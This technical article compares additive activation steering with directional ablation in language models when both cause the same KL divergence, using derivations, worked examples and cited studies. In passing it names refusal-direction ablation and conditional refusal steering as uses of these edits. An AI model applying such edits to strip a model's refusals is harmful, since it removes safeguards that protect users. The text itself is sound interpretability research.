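# Why additive steering and directional ablation behave differently at equal distribution shift

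## The interventions and how their effect on the output is measured

Activation steering methods change a language model's behaviour by editing the vectors it computes as it processes text, without changing its weights. Two of the simplest methods use a direction that represents a behaviour, such as refusing a request or flattering the user. Additive steering moves the vectors a fixed amount along that direction, while directional ablation removes each vector's component along it.

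Both edits change the probabilities that the model gives to possible next words. Researchers often summarise the size of that change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Two edits with the same KL divergence often change behaviour by different amounts. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) computed directions for seven behaviours in four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Raj then tuned the strength of random directions until they disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the learned directions did. The learned directions moved the probability of the target answer the intended way by 0.124 on average, while the random ones moved it by between 0.000 and 0.014, depending on the model.

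Interventions that change the target concept equally can also differ in how much they shift the output distribution on unrelated material. *FishBack* (2026) compared steering methods at an equal change in the target concept. On GPT-2 Small, five existing methods typically produced 1.42 to 6.52 times as much KL divergence on unrelated material as FishBack's own method.

Raj's learned and random edits are both additions and differ only in direction. Other studies vary the kind of edit but don't equalise KL divergence. No experiment seems to have compared addition with ablation at equal measured KL. The closest ablation experiment is a control in *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026), which measured how often Llama 3.3 70B answered a request with a clarifying question. Deleting a random direction changed the wording of 42 out of 50 answers in one half of the data and 44 out of 50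 in the other. The number of clarifying questions fell from 21 to 19 in the first half and stayed at 23 in the second.

### Hidden states, layers and logits

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vectors and adds it to them. The vector for one token after a given layer is its *hidden state*, written h; papers also call it the "residual stream" or "activation". Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states is a list of 4,096 numbers.

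After the last layer, the model turns the final hidden state into a score, called a *logit*, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. If token i has logit z_i, its probability is exp(z_i) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all tokens j. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If the vocabulary held just "yes" and "no", and "yes" had a logit 1.39 higher, the probabilities would be 0.8 and 0.2. An edit halfway up the stack passes through all the layers above it before it affects the logits, so even a simple change to h can have a complicated effect on the output.

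The linear representation hypothesis is that models represent concepts as directions in the space of hidden states. If it holds for some behaviour, a single direction should be enough to detect that behaviour from a hidden state and to strengthen or weaken it.

### Addition, ablation and gating

Let u be a vector of length 1 that points along the chosen direction. The dot product u·h is then the component of the hidden state along u. Addition, ablation and gated steering all have the form

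h → h + a(h)u

and they differ in the coefficient a(h), which fixes how far the edit moves a given hidden state.

For *activation addition*, a(h) = α, so the coefficient is the same for every input. A positive α strengthens the behaviour and a negative α weakens it. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a global translation, which shifts the whole distribution of hidden states without changing its shape.

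For *directional ablation*, a(h) = −u·h, so the edit is h → h − (u·h)u. It sets the component along u to zero and leaves the components orthogonal to u unchanged. *From Directions to Cones* (2025), which credits the technique to Arditi and colleagues' 2024 work on refusal, applies it at every layer and every token so that the model can never represent the direction.

For *gated steering*, a(h) = α·g(h), where g(h) is a test of the input. A hard gate gives 1 if the input passes and 0 if it fails. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) uses a hard gate, with a condition vector and a threshold that determine when to add the behaviour vector, because plain addition of a refusal vector made models refuse all requests, including harmless ones. A soft gate gives values between 0 and 1. The method Abdullaev and colleagues propose blends several shifts according to where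 the input lies, which changes the direction of the combined shift as well as its size.

In a two-dimensional example with u = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), the component of h along u is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Adding with α = 3 gives (2, 1) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.8, 3.4), whose component is 5. Ablation subtracts 2u and gives (0.8, −0.6), whose component is 0. If the gate tests whether the first coordinate exceeds 1.5, h passes, so gated addition with α = −2 also gives (0.8, −0.6). The table compares these results with the same edits applied to a second hidden state, (1, −2).

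| Edit | Result for (2, 1) | Component | Result for (1, −2) | Component |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | (2, 1) | 2 | (1, −2) | −1 |
| Addition, α = 3 | (3.8, 3.4) | 5 | (2.8, 0.4) | 2 |
| Addition, α = −2 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | (−0.2, −3.6) | −3 |
| Ablation | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | (1.6, −1.2) | 0 |
| Gated addition, α = −2 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | (1, −2) | −1 |

On the first hidden state, ablation and addition with α = −2 are the same edit. On the second, addition lowers the component from −1 to −3, while ablation raises it to 0. Addition keeps the two states' components 3 apart, but ablation sets both to 0, so later layers can no longer use the component along u to distinguish the two states.

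### Where the methods came from

Projection is the older of the two interventions and was first used to hide information. In *Null It Out* (2020), Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues tried to stop classifiers from recovering a protected attribute, such as gender, from word vectors. They trained a linear classifier to predict the attribute, projected out the direction it used, and repeated the process with a new classifier on what remained. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy had dropped from 100% to 49.3%. A small non-linear network still recovered gender 85.0% of the time, which the researchers expected because their method is only meant to defeat linear classifiers. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) later found that a single well-chosen projection hid the attribute from linear classifiers about as well as the 35 did and disturbed the rest of the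 space less.

Additive steering began as a way to change what a model writes. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran a model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one set of hidden states from the other, and added a multiple of the difference while the model processed a new prompt. This method needed only a pair of prompts, whereas earlier researchers had found such vectors by optimisation. When a vector for weddings was added at the best layer of GPT-2-XL, more than 90% of the completions mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without it.

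A single pair of prompts gives a noisy direction, so *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli et al., 2023, often cited as Rimsky et al.) averaged the difference in activations over hundreds of pairs. The prompts in each pair contained the same multiple-choice question and differed only in the answer letter at the end. The paper added the resulting vector at every token after the user's prompt, whereas Turner and colleagues had added theirs at the start of the prompt. Most later work on additive steering builds on this method.

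### Five separate choices

Editing hidden states this way requires choosing a direction, an operator, a strength, the layers, and the tokens. Published comparisons of "steering" with "ablation" often change several of these at once. Even Jalal-Kamali's careful main experiment, which uses the same direction for both operators, applies them at different layers.

| Choice | Turner and colleagues | Panickssery and colleagues | Jalal-Kamali, addition | Jalal-Kamali, ablation |
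| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direction | Difference of one prompt pair | Mean difference over many pairs | Mean difference between two groups of prompts | The same direction |
| Operator | Addition | Addition | Addition | Projection |
| Strength | Tuned, usually below 15 | Multiplier such as −1 or 1 | α from −12 to 12 | Set by each hidden state |
| Layers | One, tuned | One, such as layer 13 | Layer 40 | All 80 |
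| Tokens | Start of the prompt | All after the prompt | All | All |

Jalal-Kamali projected the component out at every layer because later layers can write it back if it is removed only at layer 40. The addition was made only at layer 40 because it carries forward without further edits. Still, a difference between the two results could come from the operator or from the number of edits, which was 80 for ablation and one for addition.

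A steering coefficient is also hard to interpret without knowing the length of the hidden state it modifies. Jalal-Kamali's largest coefficient was 12, and the median hidden state at that layer had a length of 12.1, so the added vector was about as long as the hidden state itself.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. It can be confused with an intervention, but it does not change a hidden state by itself. It should therefore be compared with other ways to find a direction, such as taking the mean difference or using the weights of a trained classifier. Once PCA has found a direction, a researcher can add it or project it out. Ravfogel and colleagues describe an example of projection from 2016, in which Bolukbasi and colleagues took the differences between word pairs such as "he" and "she", used PCA to find their main directions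 of variation, and projected those directions out of neutral words by zeroing the words' components along them.

PCA is a way to choose a direction, while ablation is an operation applied to one, so the two can't be compared directly. If an experiment adds a PCA direction in one condition and ablates a mean-difference direction in the other, a difference in the results could come from the direction, the operator, or both. Testing each direction with each operator separates their effects.

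### KL divergence

For two distributions p and q over the same tokens, the KL divergence is

D(p‖q) = Σ p_i ln(p_i / q_i)

where the sum runs over all tokens. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat.

Suppose the unedited model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" 0.2, and an edit changes these to 0.6 and 0.4. Then D = 0.8 ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4) = 0.2301 − 0.1386 = 0.0915 nats. A different edit that raises "yes" to 0.931 and lowers "no" to 0.069 also gives 0.0915 nats. If saying "yes" is the behaviour of interest, the first edit suppresses it and the second strengthens it, at the same KL divergence. A *behaviour score* distinguishes the two edits because, unlike KL divergence, it tracks the direction of change in the tokens that matter. Raj's score, for instance, is the probability of the answer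 that shows the behaviour, out of the two offered.

*Matched KL* means setting the strength of each edit so that all of them produce the same average KL divergence on a stated set of prompts. These prompts are usually neutral, meaning unrelated to the target behaviour, so that the KL measures side effects. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) searched for the strength at which each direction gave a KL between 0.09 and 0.11 nats, close to the yes/no example above. The search used only neutral prompts and no behaviour scores, so that nobody could tune an edit towards a good result. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) uses KL as a ceiling instead, setting the strength of an additive edit by bounding the KL between the outputs before and after it.

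The older practice is to match the length of the added vector. Luo and colleagues object that vectors of equal length can change the output by different amounts, because the layers above an edit may respond strongly to one direction and hardly at all to another. For small edits, the KL divergence grows with the square of the strength times a factor that depends on the direction, and matching length does not control that factor.

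Under its formula, ablation moves each hidden state by a different distance, so there is no single length for addition to match. Ablation also has no strength to tune, so a matched comparison would have to measure the KL divergence it causes and then adjust α until addition causes the same divergence.

### What a matched KL depends on

Two studies that report matched KL can be measuring different quantities, partly because KL depends on the order of the two distributions. In the yes/no example, D(unedited‖edited) is 0.0915 nats and D(edited‖unedited) is 0.1046. The gap widens when an edit promotes an unlikely token. Raising a token from 1% to 10% in a two-token vocabulary gives 0.071 nats with the unedited distribution first and 0.144 with the edited one first. Raj puts the unedited distribution first, as do Luo and colleagues, which weights each token by its probability under the unedited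 model.

The baseline can differ as well. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) routes the computation through a sparse pathway that only approximately reconstructs the model's hidden states. It measures the matched KL between the steered pathway and the same pathway at zero strength, and reports the KL from the reconstruction separately. Two methods matched this way could still be at different distances from the original model.

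The comparison also depends on how many tokens are measured. Raj measured KL only at the position where the model is about to answer, while Luo and colleagues used a fixed span of 16 tokens. An edit applied to every token keeps acting as the text continues, but the effect of an edit at the start of the prompt may fade. Two edits with the same KL at one position may therefore not match over 16 tokens.

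Raj measured KL on 48 prompts, eight from each of the six behaviours other than the target, and accepted a random direction if its KL was within 10% of the learned direction's. This produced a match in 94.7% of attempts overall but only 82.0% on Mistral 7B. Luo and colleagues used a separate bank of neutral prompts and warn that the match holds only for that bank and for the token span and model setting they chose.

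When comparing addition with ablation, the choice of prompts may well matter more than the other measurement choices. Addition moves every hidden state by α regardless of the prompt, while ablation moves each hidden state by its own component along u, which may be small on neutral text and large on prompts that elicit the behaviour. An α that gives both interventions the same distribution shift on neutral text can therefore give them very different shifts on the prompts used to score the behaviour.

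## Theory: what equal KL divergence fixes and what it leaves free

Addition and ablation along the same direction u differ only in how the coefficient a(h) varies across hidden states. Average KL divergence depends on the square of that coefficient, while the average change in behaviour depends on the coefficient itself. Two operators can therefore produce the same average KL but different average changes in behaviour.

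Several papers derive the KL formula for a vector added to a hidden state. A little algebra extends it to a coefficient that depends on the input, but no published work seems to have used the extended formula to compare addition with ablation. The comparisons below, including the two regimes and the worked example, are new derivations that predict what a matched experiment should find.

### How KL divergence depends on the size of an edit

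Suppose an edit changes the logit of token i by d_i, and p is the unedited distribution. The KL divergence with the unedited distribution first is exactly

KL = ln(Σ p_i exp(d_i)) − Σ p_i d_i

When the changes are small, the first-order terms cancel and leave half the variance of d_i, weighting each token by its probability:

KL ≈ ½ Var_p(d)

Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, give this variance interpretation for vectors added just before the model computes its logits. Raising every logit by the same amount is a change with zero variance, so the KL divergence is zero. They put the edited distribution first in the KL divergence, but at this level of approximation both orders give the same value.

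The variance also equals dᵀFd, where F = diag(p) − ppᵀ is the Fisher information matrix of the softmax. An edit at an intermediate layer reaches the logits through the layers above it. For a small edit, those layers act like a matrix J, the Jacobian, whose entries are the rates at which each logit changes with each coordinate of h. Moving h by a(h)u therefore changes the logits by about a(h)Ju. Substituting this for d and averaging over prompts gives

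E[KL] ≈ ½ E[a(h)² g(h)], with g(h) = uᵀG(h)u and G(h) = JᵀFJ

The number g(h) measures how sensitive the output is to movement along u at that hidden state. *FishBack* proves the formula for any small shift of a single hidden state. It calls G the pullback Fisher metric because J maps the output's Fisher matrix back to the edited layer.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, derived the same matrix and checked the formula against measured KL. They added 64 random unit vectors to hidden states in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, at 14 strengths from 0.3 to 128. The predicted KL closely tracked the measured KL, both for the next token and for tokens up to 16 positions later. This supports the formula for random directions, but it could be less accurate for a learned direction or a coefficient that varies with the input.

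The matrix G is very uneven across directions. In GPT-2 Small, whose hidden states have 768 dimensions, *FishBack* found that sensitivity is spread over the equivalent of about 18 directions at layer 3 and 131 at layer 11. Shafran and Geva, who counted directions differently, found medians of 23 to 47 in larger models, or about 1% of the dimensions. Comparing addition and ablation along the same u removes differences in sensitivity between directions, but g(h) still varies from prompt to prompt.

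### How behaviour depends on the same edit

Let s(h) be the behaviour score as a function of the hidden state, and ∇s(h) its gradient, the direction in which it rises fastest. A small edit changes the score by about a(h)b(h), where b(h) = u·∇s(h), so on average

E[Δs] ≈ E[a(h) b(h)]

For a vector added with the same coefficient throughout, Luo and colleagues combine the two formulas to get a change in behaviour of about √(2κ) times b/√g, where κ is the matched KL. Matching KL removes the effect of the vector's length, so the remaining differences depend on how well the direction lines up with the behaviour's gradient, which their audit is meant to isolate.

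Shafran and Geva split b(h) further, for scores that measure the total probability P of a set of tokens. They write it as a product of three factors:

- capacity, which is √g, the sensitivity of the whole output to movement along u;
- responsiveness, which is √(P(1−P)), and is largest when the behaviour is neither very unlikely nor nearly certain;
- alignment, the correlation ρ between a token's membership in the set and the change in its logit.

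Capacity drops out when the KL at a given hidden state is fixed at κ, leaving a change in P of at most about

√(2κ) · √(P(1−P)) · |ρ|

At 0.1 nats and perfect alignment, this change is 22 percentage points when P is 50% and 4.5 points when P is 1%. The same KL therefore allows much more change on some prompts than on others, whichever operator is used.

Alignment can vary as much as responsiveness, even within one prompt. In an example from Shafran and Geva, a text describes box A as blue and box B as green, then asks for the colour of box A. They applied a "green" direction at different tokens and calculated its effect on the probability of the answer "green". The output was most sensitive at the last token, but alignment there was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the earlier word "green". The first-order effect was 3.2 times larger at the earlier word. If both edits caused the same KL at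 the answer, it would be about 6 times larger (0.88/0.14).

### What the match leaves free

Matching KL fixes E[a²g], a weighted mean square of the coefficient. It does not fix the coefficient's mean or sign, or which prompts have the large values. For example, on four prompts with the same sensitivity g, coefficients of (2, 2, 2, 2), (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, −2, 2, −2) all have a mean square of 4, so they cause the same average KL. Their means are 2, 1 and 0, so if b is also the same on every prompt, the average changes in behaviour are in the ratio 2 : 1 : 0. If only the first prompt can show the behaviour, the ratio is 2 : 4 : 2, and the edit concentrated on that prompt has the largest effect.

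The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the best possible coefficient along a fixed u. For a given average KL of κ,

|E[a b]| ≤ √(2κ) · √(E[b²/g])

and the two sides are equal only when a(h) is proportional to b(h)/g(h), the change in behaviour per unit of sensitivity. Addition is the best operator along u if that ratio is the same for every hidden state. Ablation is the best if the ratio is proportional to u·h, meaning that behaviour becomes easier to change as the feature gets stronger. Real models need not satisfy either condition, in which case both operators fall short of the bound, and the one whose coefficient better follows b/g has the larger effect.

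Addition and ablation also differ in how they respond to small errors in u. Addition uses u only to set the direction of movement. *FishBack* shows that errors along directions the output is insensitive to add almost nothing to the KL, and most directions are like this. Ablation also uses u to measure how much of the feature is present, so an error that doesn't matter for the movement can still make the measurement inaccurate.

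Suppose the output depends only on the first coordinate of h, so the right direction is (1, 0), but a researcher has estimated (0.8, 0.6). Adding along the estimate shifts the first coordinate of every state by 0.8α. Matching KL raises α by a quarter, which gives the same output as adding along the right direction. Matching KL can't correct ablation this way. On h = (4, 0), the estimated component is 3.2, and removing it lowers the first coordinate to 1.44 instead of 0. On h = (0, 5), where the feature is absent, the estimated component is 3, and removing it lowers the first coordinate to −2.4. How much this matters in a real model depends on how much its hidden states vary along directions to which the output is insensitive.

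### When every prompt responds equally

The simplest case is one in which g and b are the same for every hidden state, and u·h has mean m and standard deviation σ. Ablation's coefficient is −u·h, so its mean square is m² + σ². Addition causes the same KL when α has size √(m² + σ²). The average change in behaviour is proportional to the average coefficient, which is |m| in size for ablation and √(m² + σ²) for addition. Ablation therefore achieves

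|m| / √(m² + σ²)

of the effect of addition. The ratio can't exceed 1, so ablation never does better in this regime, and it only equals addition when every hidden state has the same component.

| Mean m | Standard deviation σ | Average shift under ablation | Shift under addition at equal KL | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 3.16 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2.24 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

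The loss comes partly from hidden states that ablation moves the wrong way. If the components follow a normal distribution with m = 1 and σ = 2, about 31% are negative, and ablation raises these to zero while lowering the rest. With m = 3 and σ = 1, only about 0.1% are negative. Even when all components are positive, uneven coefficients cause more KL than equal ones with the same mean, because KL grows with the square of the coefficient.

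Full ablation is often too large for the small-edit formulas to be accurate. The ratio holds more reliably for weak ablation, h → h − λ(u·h)u with λ near 0, which removes only a small fraction of each hidden state's component along u. The factor λ multiplies every coefficient equally, so it cancels from the ratio. The mean m is measured from the origin of the hidden-state space, so adding the same offset to every hidden state would change it.

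Measurements by Shafran and Geva suggest that real prompts don't respond equally. For each of 50 concepts, they calculated the best direction for promoting it in different contexts. In most of their models, the best directions for the same concept had a cosine similarity below 0.2. A direction chosen in one context had at most 40% of the best achievable alignment in another, and less than 10% in early layers. With a fixed direction, b(h) can change sign between prompts, in which case a constant α moves some of them the wrong way. The equal-response case is probably a better guide to a narrow set of prompts, such as multiple-choice questions in one format, than to varied text.

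### When the behaviour depends on the feature being present

Now suppose the behaviour can change only on prompts where the feature is present. This could be because the score counts only those prompts, as when a researcher measures refusal only on harmful requests, or because the behaviour is very unlikely to appear on other prompts.

Suppose a fraction f of prompts have component z, the rest have component 0, and g is the same for all prompts. Ablation shifts the prompts with the feature by z and leaves the others unchanged, so its mean square coefficient is fz². Addition reaches the same KL by shifting every prompt by √f·z. On prompts with the feature, ablation's shift is therefore 1/√f times as large as addition's, or about 3.2 times as large if 10% of prompts have the feature.

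If the behaviour is instead equally sensitive on all prompts and the score averages over them, the average shift is fz for ablation and √f·z for addition. Ablation's average shift is then √f, or 0.32, times addition's. The edits and their KL are the same in both calculations, which differ only in which prompts affect the score.

Shafran and Geva found evidence that a behaviour's sensitivity depends on context. When they added directions weakly enough to keep the text mostly fluent, about 94.5% of the gain in probability went to tokens that were already among the model's top 2.5%. On ordinary web text, the effect was 95% smaller for prompts where a concept had low responsiveness than for prompts where all three factors were high. These experiments only added directions, usually to promote a concept, so they support the assumption behind this regime but do not test its prediction about ablation.

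Ablation has the advantage when moving along u changes the probabilities of other tokens on feature-free prompts, because addition then causes KL there without changing the behaviour. A low chance of the behaviour on those prompts isn't enough on its own to favour ablation. If moving along u also has little effect on the rest of the output there, addition causes almost no KL on those prompts and can use a larger α.

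### A worked example

The small-edit formulas are approximate, but a model with two possible outputs is simple enough to calculate exactly. In this example, the model either shows a behaviour or doesn't, and the log-odds of showing it are z − 2, where z = u·h. The component z is 4 on 10% of prompts and 0 on the other 90%.

Before any edit, the behaviour has a logit of 2 on prompts with the feature, so the model shows it 88.1% of the time. On the other prompts, the logit is −2 and the rate is 11.9%. Prompts with the feature make up 10% of the total, so the overall rate is 0.1 × 88.1% + 0.9 × 11.9% = 19.5%.

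Ablation sets z to 0, which lowers the logit on feature-bearing prompts from 2 to −2. The KL on each of these prompts is

0.881 ln(0.881/0.119) + 0.119 ln(0.119/0.881) = 1.523 nats

The other prompts don't change, so the average KL is 0.152 nats. A constant subtraction of 2.02, found numerically, causes the same average KL.

| | Unedited | Ablation | Subtracting 2.02 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour rate where z = 4 | 88.1% | 11.9% | 49.4% |
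| Behaviour rate where z = 0 | 11.9% | 11.9% | 1.8% |
| Overall behaviour rate | 19.5% | 11.9% | 6.5% |
| KL where z = 4 | 0 | 1.523 | 0.336 |
| KL where z = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.132 |
| Average KL | 0 | 0.152 | 0.152 |

On prompts that contain the feature, ablation reduces the rate of the behaviour to 12%, while subtraction leaves it near 50%. Across all prompts, subtraction suppresses the behaviour more, because it also lowers the 11.9% rate on prompts without the feature, which are the majority. Those prompts account for 78% of the KL divergence that subtraction causes.

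The logistic curve has the same slope at 2 and −2, so the two groups of prompts are equally sensitive before the edit. The equal-response regime therefore applies to the overall rate, and the feature-dependent regime applies to the rate on feature-bearing prompts alone. A researcher who wants fewer harmful answers to a rare kind of request would prefer ablation here, while one who wants the behaviour to be rarer everywhere would prefer subtraction.

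The result is different again when we measure how well the model distinguishes the two groups. The difference between their behaviour rates starts at 76 percentage points. Ablation reduces it to zero, while subtraction reduces it to 48 points and leaves the difference in logits unchanged at 4.

The advantage of ablation on feature-bearing prompts nearly disappears if feature-free prompts almost never show the behaviour. If the logit is instead z − 5 and z is 6 on feature-bearing prompts, those prompts show the behaviour 73.1% of the time, compared with 0.7% for feature-free prompts. Ablation causes an average KL divergence of 0.308 nats and reduces the rate on feature-bearing prompts to 0.7%. Subtracting about 5.6, which gives the same average KL, reduces it to 1.0%. Subtraction causes little KL on feature-free prompts because they almost never show the behaviour and the model has only two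 outputs, so the edit has no other tokens to disturb. A real vocabulary has many other tokens that u may affect.

### Inducing a behaviour and matching on neutral prompts

In the original example, ablation can't induce the behaviour on prompts where z = 0, because its coefficient is zero there. Adding 4 raises the rate of the behaviour on those prompts from 11.9% to 88.1%. A comparison of how well the two operators induce a behaviour would therefore favour addition at any KL. Ablation could raise the rate only on hidden states with a negative component, by bringing that component up to zero.

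The zero coefficient also causes a problem for the usual matching procedure. If z = 0 on every neutral prompt, ablation produces no KL divergence on those prompts, and the only matched addition has α = 0. Ablation would still reduce the behaviour from 88.1% to 11.9% on prompts that contain the feature, while the matched addition would have no effect.

Real neutral prompts are unlikely to have components of exactly zero, but small components produce nearly the same result. If their root-mean-square component is 0.2 and their sensitivity is uniform, a matched subtraction is about 0.2. This lowers the behaviour rate on prompts with the feature only from 88.1% to 85.8%. The result depends as much on how rare the feature is in the neutral prompts as on any difference between the operators.

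Matching on neutral prompts is still a reasonable way to measure side effects, and by that measure ablation has small side effects here. An experiment would have to report KL on both neutral prompts and the prompts used to score the behaviour to separate the effect of the feature's rarity from a difference between the operators, and it could match on each set in turn.

### Where the small-edit formula fails

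The quadratic formula can be noticeably wrong at the KL values researchers use. In the earlier yes/no example, both edits produce a KL divergence of 0.0915 nats, but the formula gives 0.077 nats for the drop in "yes" from 0.8 to 0.6 (16% too low) and 0.118 nats for the rise to 0.931 (29% too high). In a two-token vocabulary, the formula underestimates KL when an edit promotes the less likely token and overestimates it when an edit promotes the more likely one, at least for moderate edits.

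In the worked example, this makes the formula underestimate the KL of ablation and overestimate that of the matched subtraction. Both have a true average KL of 0.152 nats, but the formula gives 0.084 for ablation and 0.215 for subtraction. Someone who used the formula to choose the size of the subtraction would pick 1.26, which causes a KL of 0.067 nats, less than half of ablation's. The formula correctly predicts that subtraction has the larger effect on the overall rate, but it predicts a ratio of 0.32 between ablation's effect and subtraction's, when the exact ratio is 0.59. A real experiment should therefore measure the KL of each edit rather than calculate it from G.

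Published bounds limit the error but don't remove it. Entesari and colleagues show that neither the true KL nor the quadratic value is always the larger, and that neither exceeds half the squared length of the change in logits. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* derives a bound for edits at intermediate layers. It assumes that the Jacobian changes by at most L per unit of distance along the edit. Writing r for the length of Ju and a for the coefficient, the bound is

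KL ≤ ¼ a²r² + ¼ L r |a|³ + (1/16) L²a⁴

The first term covers the linear effect of the edit, and the other two allow for curvature in the layers above it. The worked example has no curvature. If we treat the edit as moving only one of the two logits, the bound for ablation on a prompt that contains the feature is 4 nats. Softmax ignores a constant added to both logits, so we can also treat the same edit as moving them half as much in opposite directions. This lowers the bound to 2 nats, closer to the true value of 1.52.

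The paper uses its bound to set a maximum steering strength for a KL budget of 0.001 nats. When L is close to zero, that maximum is about 2√0.001/r. But the researchers estimate r as the median over 50 hidden states, so the bound doesn't guarantee that states with a larger r stay within the budget. For ablation, the coefficient in the bound is u·h, which differs for each hidden state. The curvature terms grow with the third and fourth powers of u·h, so a few prompts where it is very large could dominate the error.

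*FishBack* gives a critical radius within which the quadratic approximation to KL is reliable, and treats the quality of the direction it recommends as a separate question. In a simulated softmax model, the steps had a median size of 82 to 1,183 times that radius, but the recommended direction remained almost identical to the exact best one, with cosine similarities of 0.997 or higher. Large edits can therefore make the approximation's KL values unreliable without making its recommended direction useless. The simulation didn't test whether a ranking of operators would also remain reliable.

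For very large edits, KL no longer grows with the square of the edit's size. If the edited distribution comes first, the KL at one token position can't exceed −ln p, where p is the original model's probability for its least likely token. Entesari and colleagues measured a competing method whose steering vectors were 5.5 times as long as those from unregularised steering. Its KL was only 1.9 times as large, whereas quadratic growth along a single direction would make it about 31 times as large. The two methods also used different directions, so saturation may explain only part of the gap.

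The formula describes a single edit, so ablation at every layer complicates it. Each later projection acts on a hidden state that earlier projections have already changed, and removes only what the layers in between have added back along the ablated direction. The KL of the whole edit depends on the variance of the summed logit changes, so it isn't the sum of the separate KLs. Two edits that change the logits in the same way together cause four times the KL of one, and two whose changes cancel cause none. The same applies to edits at several tokens.

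Two edits with equal KL on a fixed text can differ in KL when each model continues from its own words. Entesari and colleagues write the KL of a whole response as a sum of per-token terms, each averaged over the text the edited model has produced so far. An edit that changes early words also changes later hidden states. If ablation stops the model from writing about the feature, later components along u may shrink, and the coefficient shrinks with them, whereas addition still moves every later state by α.

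## Theory: the zero point and the length of the hidden state

Directional ablation treats a component of zero, measured from the origin of the hidden-state space, as the absence of a concept. But a model need not keep its neutral states near the origin. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, doubt that it does, because typical hidden states often lie far from the origin and most behaviours in a network are typically present to some degree. If ordinary text has a component of 3 along u, ablation lowers it by 3 and so changes the hidden states of text unrelated to the concept.

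Additive steering moves every hidden state by α wherever the origin is, so shifting the origin changes only ablation. The length of the hidden state affects both operators, but in different ways.

### The component that hidden states share

In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023), Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues write a hidden state as the sum of a multiple of the behaviour's vector, an offset b common to all states, and everything else. They looked for the offset by measuring the average cosine similarity between pairs of hidden states, which would be near zero if the states pointed evenly in all directions. They found an offset at every layer of the four GPT-2 models and a substantial one in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. The offset was much smaller in Llama 2, though not zero, so it needs to be measured again in newer models.

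The offset can hide the concept in a plain average. Jorgensen and colleagues averaged the hidden states of GPT-2 XL at layer 29 separately over fantasy, science fiction and sports stories, and listed the five vocabulary tokens that best matched each average. All three lists were the same: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". After they subtracted the average over general text, the fantasy list began with "enchanted" and "mystical", and the sports list included "victorious". The subtraction also improved additive steering. In GPT-J, adding centred vectors at layer 15 raised accuracy on six word tasks from 29.2% to 45.7%.

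Computing a mean-difference direction already does this subtraction, because b appears in both averages and cancels. But this doesn't make u orthogonal to b, so u·b can still be large. It can also be small even when b is large. For example, a random unit vector in 4,096 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with any fixed vector, so ablating it removes very little of b. A researcher can find out how much ablating a learned direction removes by measuring u·h on ordinary text.

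### Adding 3 to every component

In the earlier worked example, the log-odds of the behaviour were z − 2, with z = 4 on 10% of prompts and z = 0 on the rest. If we add 3 to every z and make the log-odds z − 5, the unedited model behaves as before, but its components are 7 and 3 instead of 4 and 0. Ablation sets both to zero, which lowers the log-odds to −5 on every prompt. Subtracting 4.80 from z on every prompt causes the same average KL.

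| | Unedited | Ablation, no offset | Ablation, offset of 3 | Subtracting 4.80 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour rate, feature present | 88.1% | 11.9% | 0.7% | 5.7% |
| Behaviour rate, feature absent | 11.9% | 11.9% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Overall behaviour rate | 19.5% | 11.9% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| KL, feature present | 0 | 1.523 | 4.045 | 2.162 |
| KL, feature absent | 0 | 0 | 0.237 | 0.447 |
| Average KL | 0 | 0.152 | 0.618 | 0.618 |

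The offset quadruples ablation's KL, and about a third of the new total comes from prompts without the feature. The offset also removes most of the difference between the operators. Without it, subtraction lowered the overall rate to 6.5%, compared with 11.9% for ablation at equal KL, but both reach 0.7% when the offset is included.

The reason is that plain ablation contains an addition. If z has mean m, then

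−z = −(z − m) − m

The term −(z − m) removes the differences between hidden states, and the term −m is activation addition with α = −m. In the example, the constant term −m supplies 10% of the coefficient's mean square, m² + σ², without the offset and 89% with it. In an experiment that compares plain ablation with addition, the ablation may therefore consist largely of addition.

The offset also changes the result of matching on neutral prompts. Without it, ablation did nothing to prompts that lacked the feature, so the matched addition was zero. With it, ablation lowers each of those prompts by 3, so the matched subtraction is also 3. On prompts with the feature, this subtraction leaves the behaviour rate at 26.9%, while ablation leaves it at 0.7%.

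### Setting the component to an ordinary value

The remedy is to move the component to a reference value c instead of zero:

h → h − (u·h − c)u

This is affine ablation, also called mean ablation when c is the average of u·h over some reference text. In the example, ordinary prompts have z = 3. Setting c = 3 leaves them unchanged and lowers z on the other prompts from 7 to 3, which restores the results of ablation without an offset: a rate of 11.9% on every prompt and an average KL of 0.152 nats.

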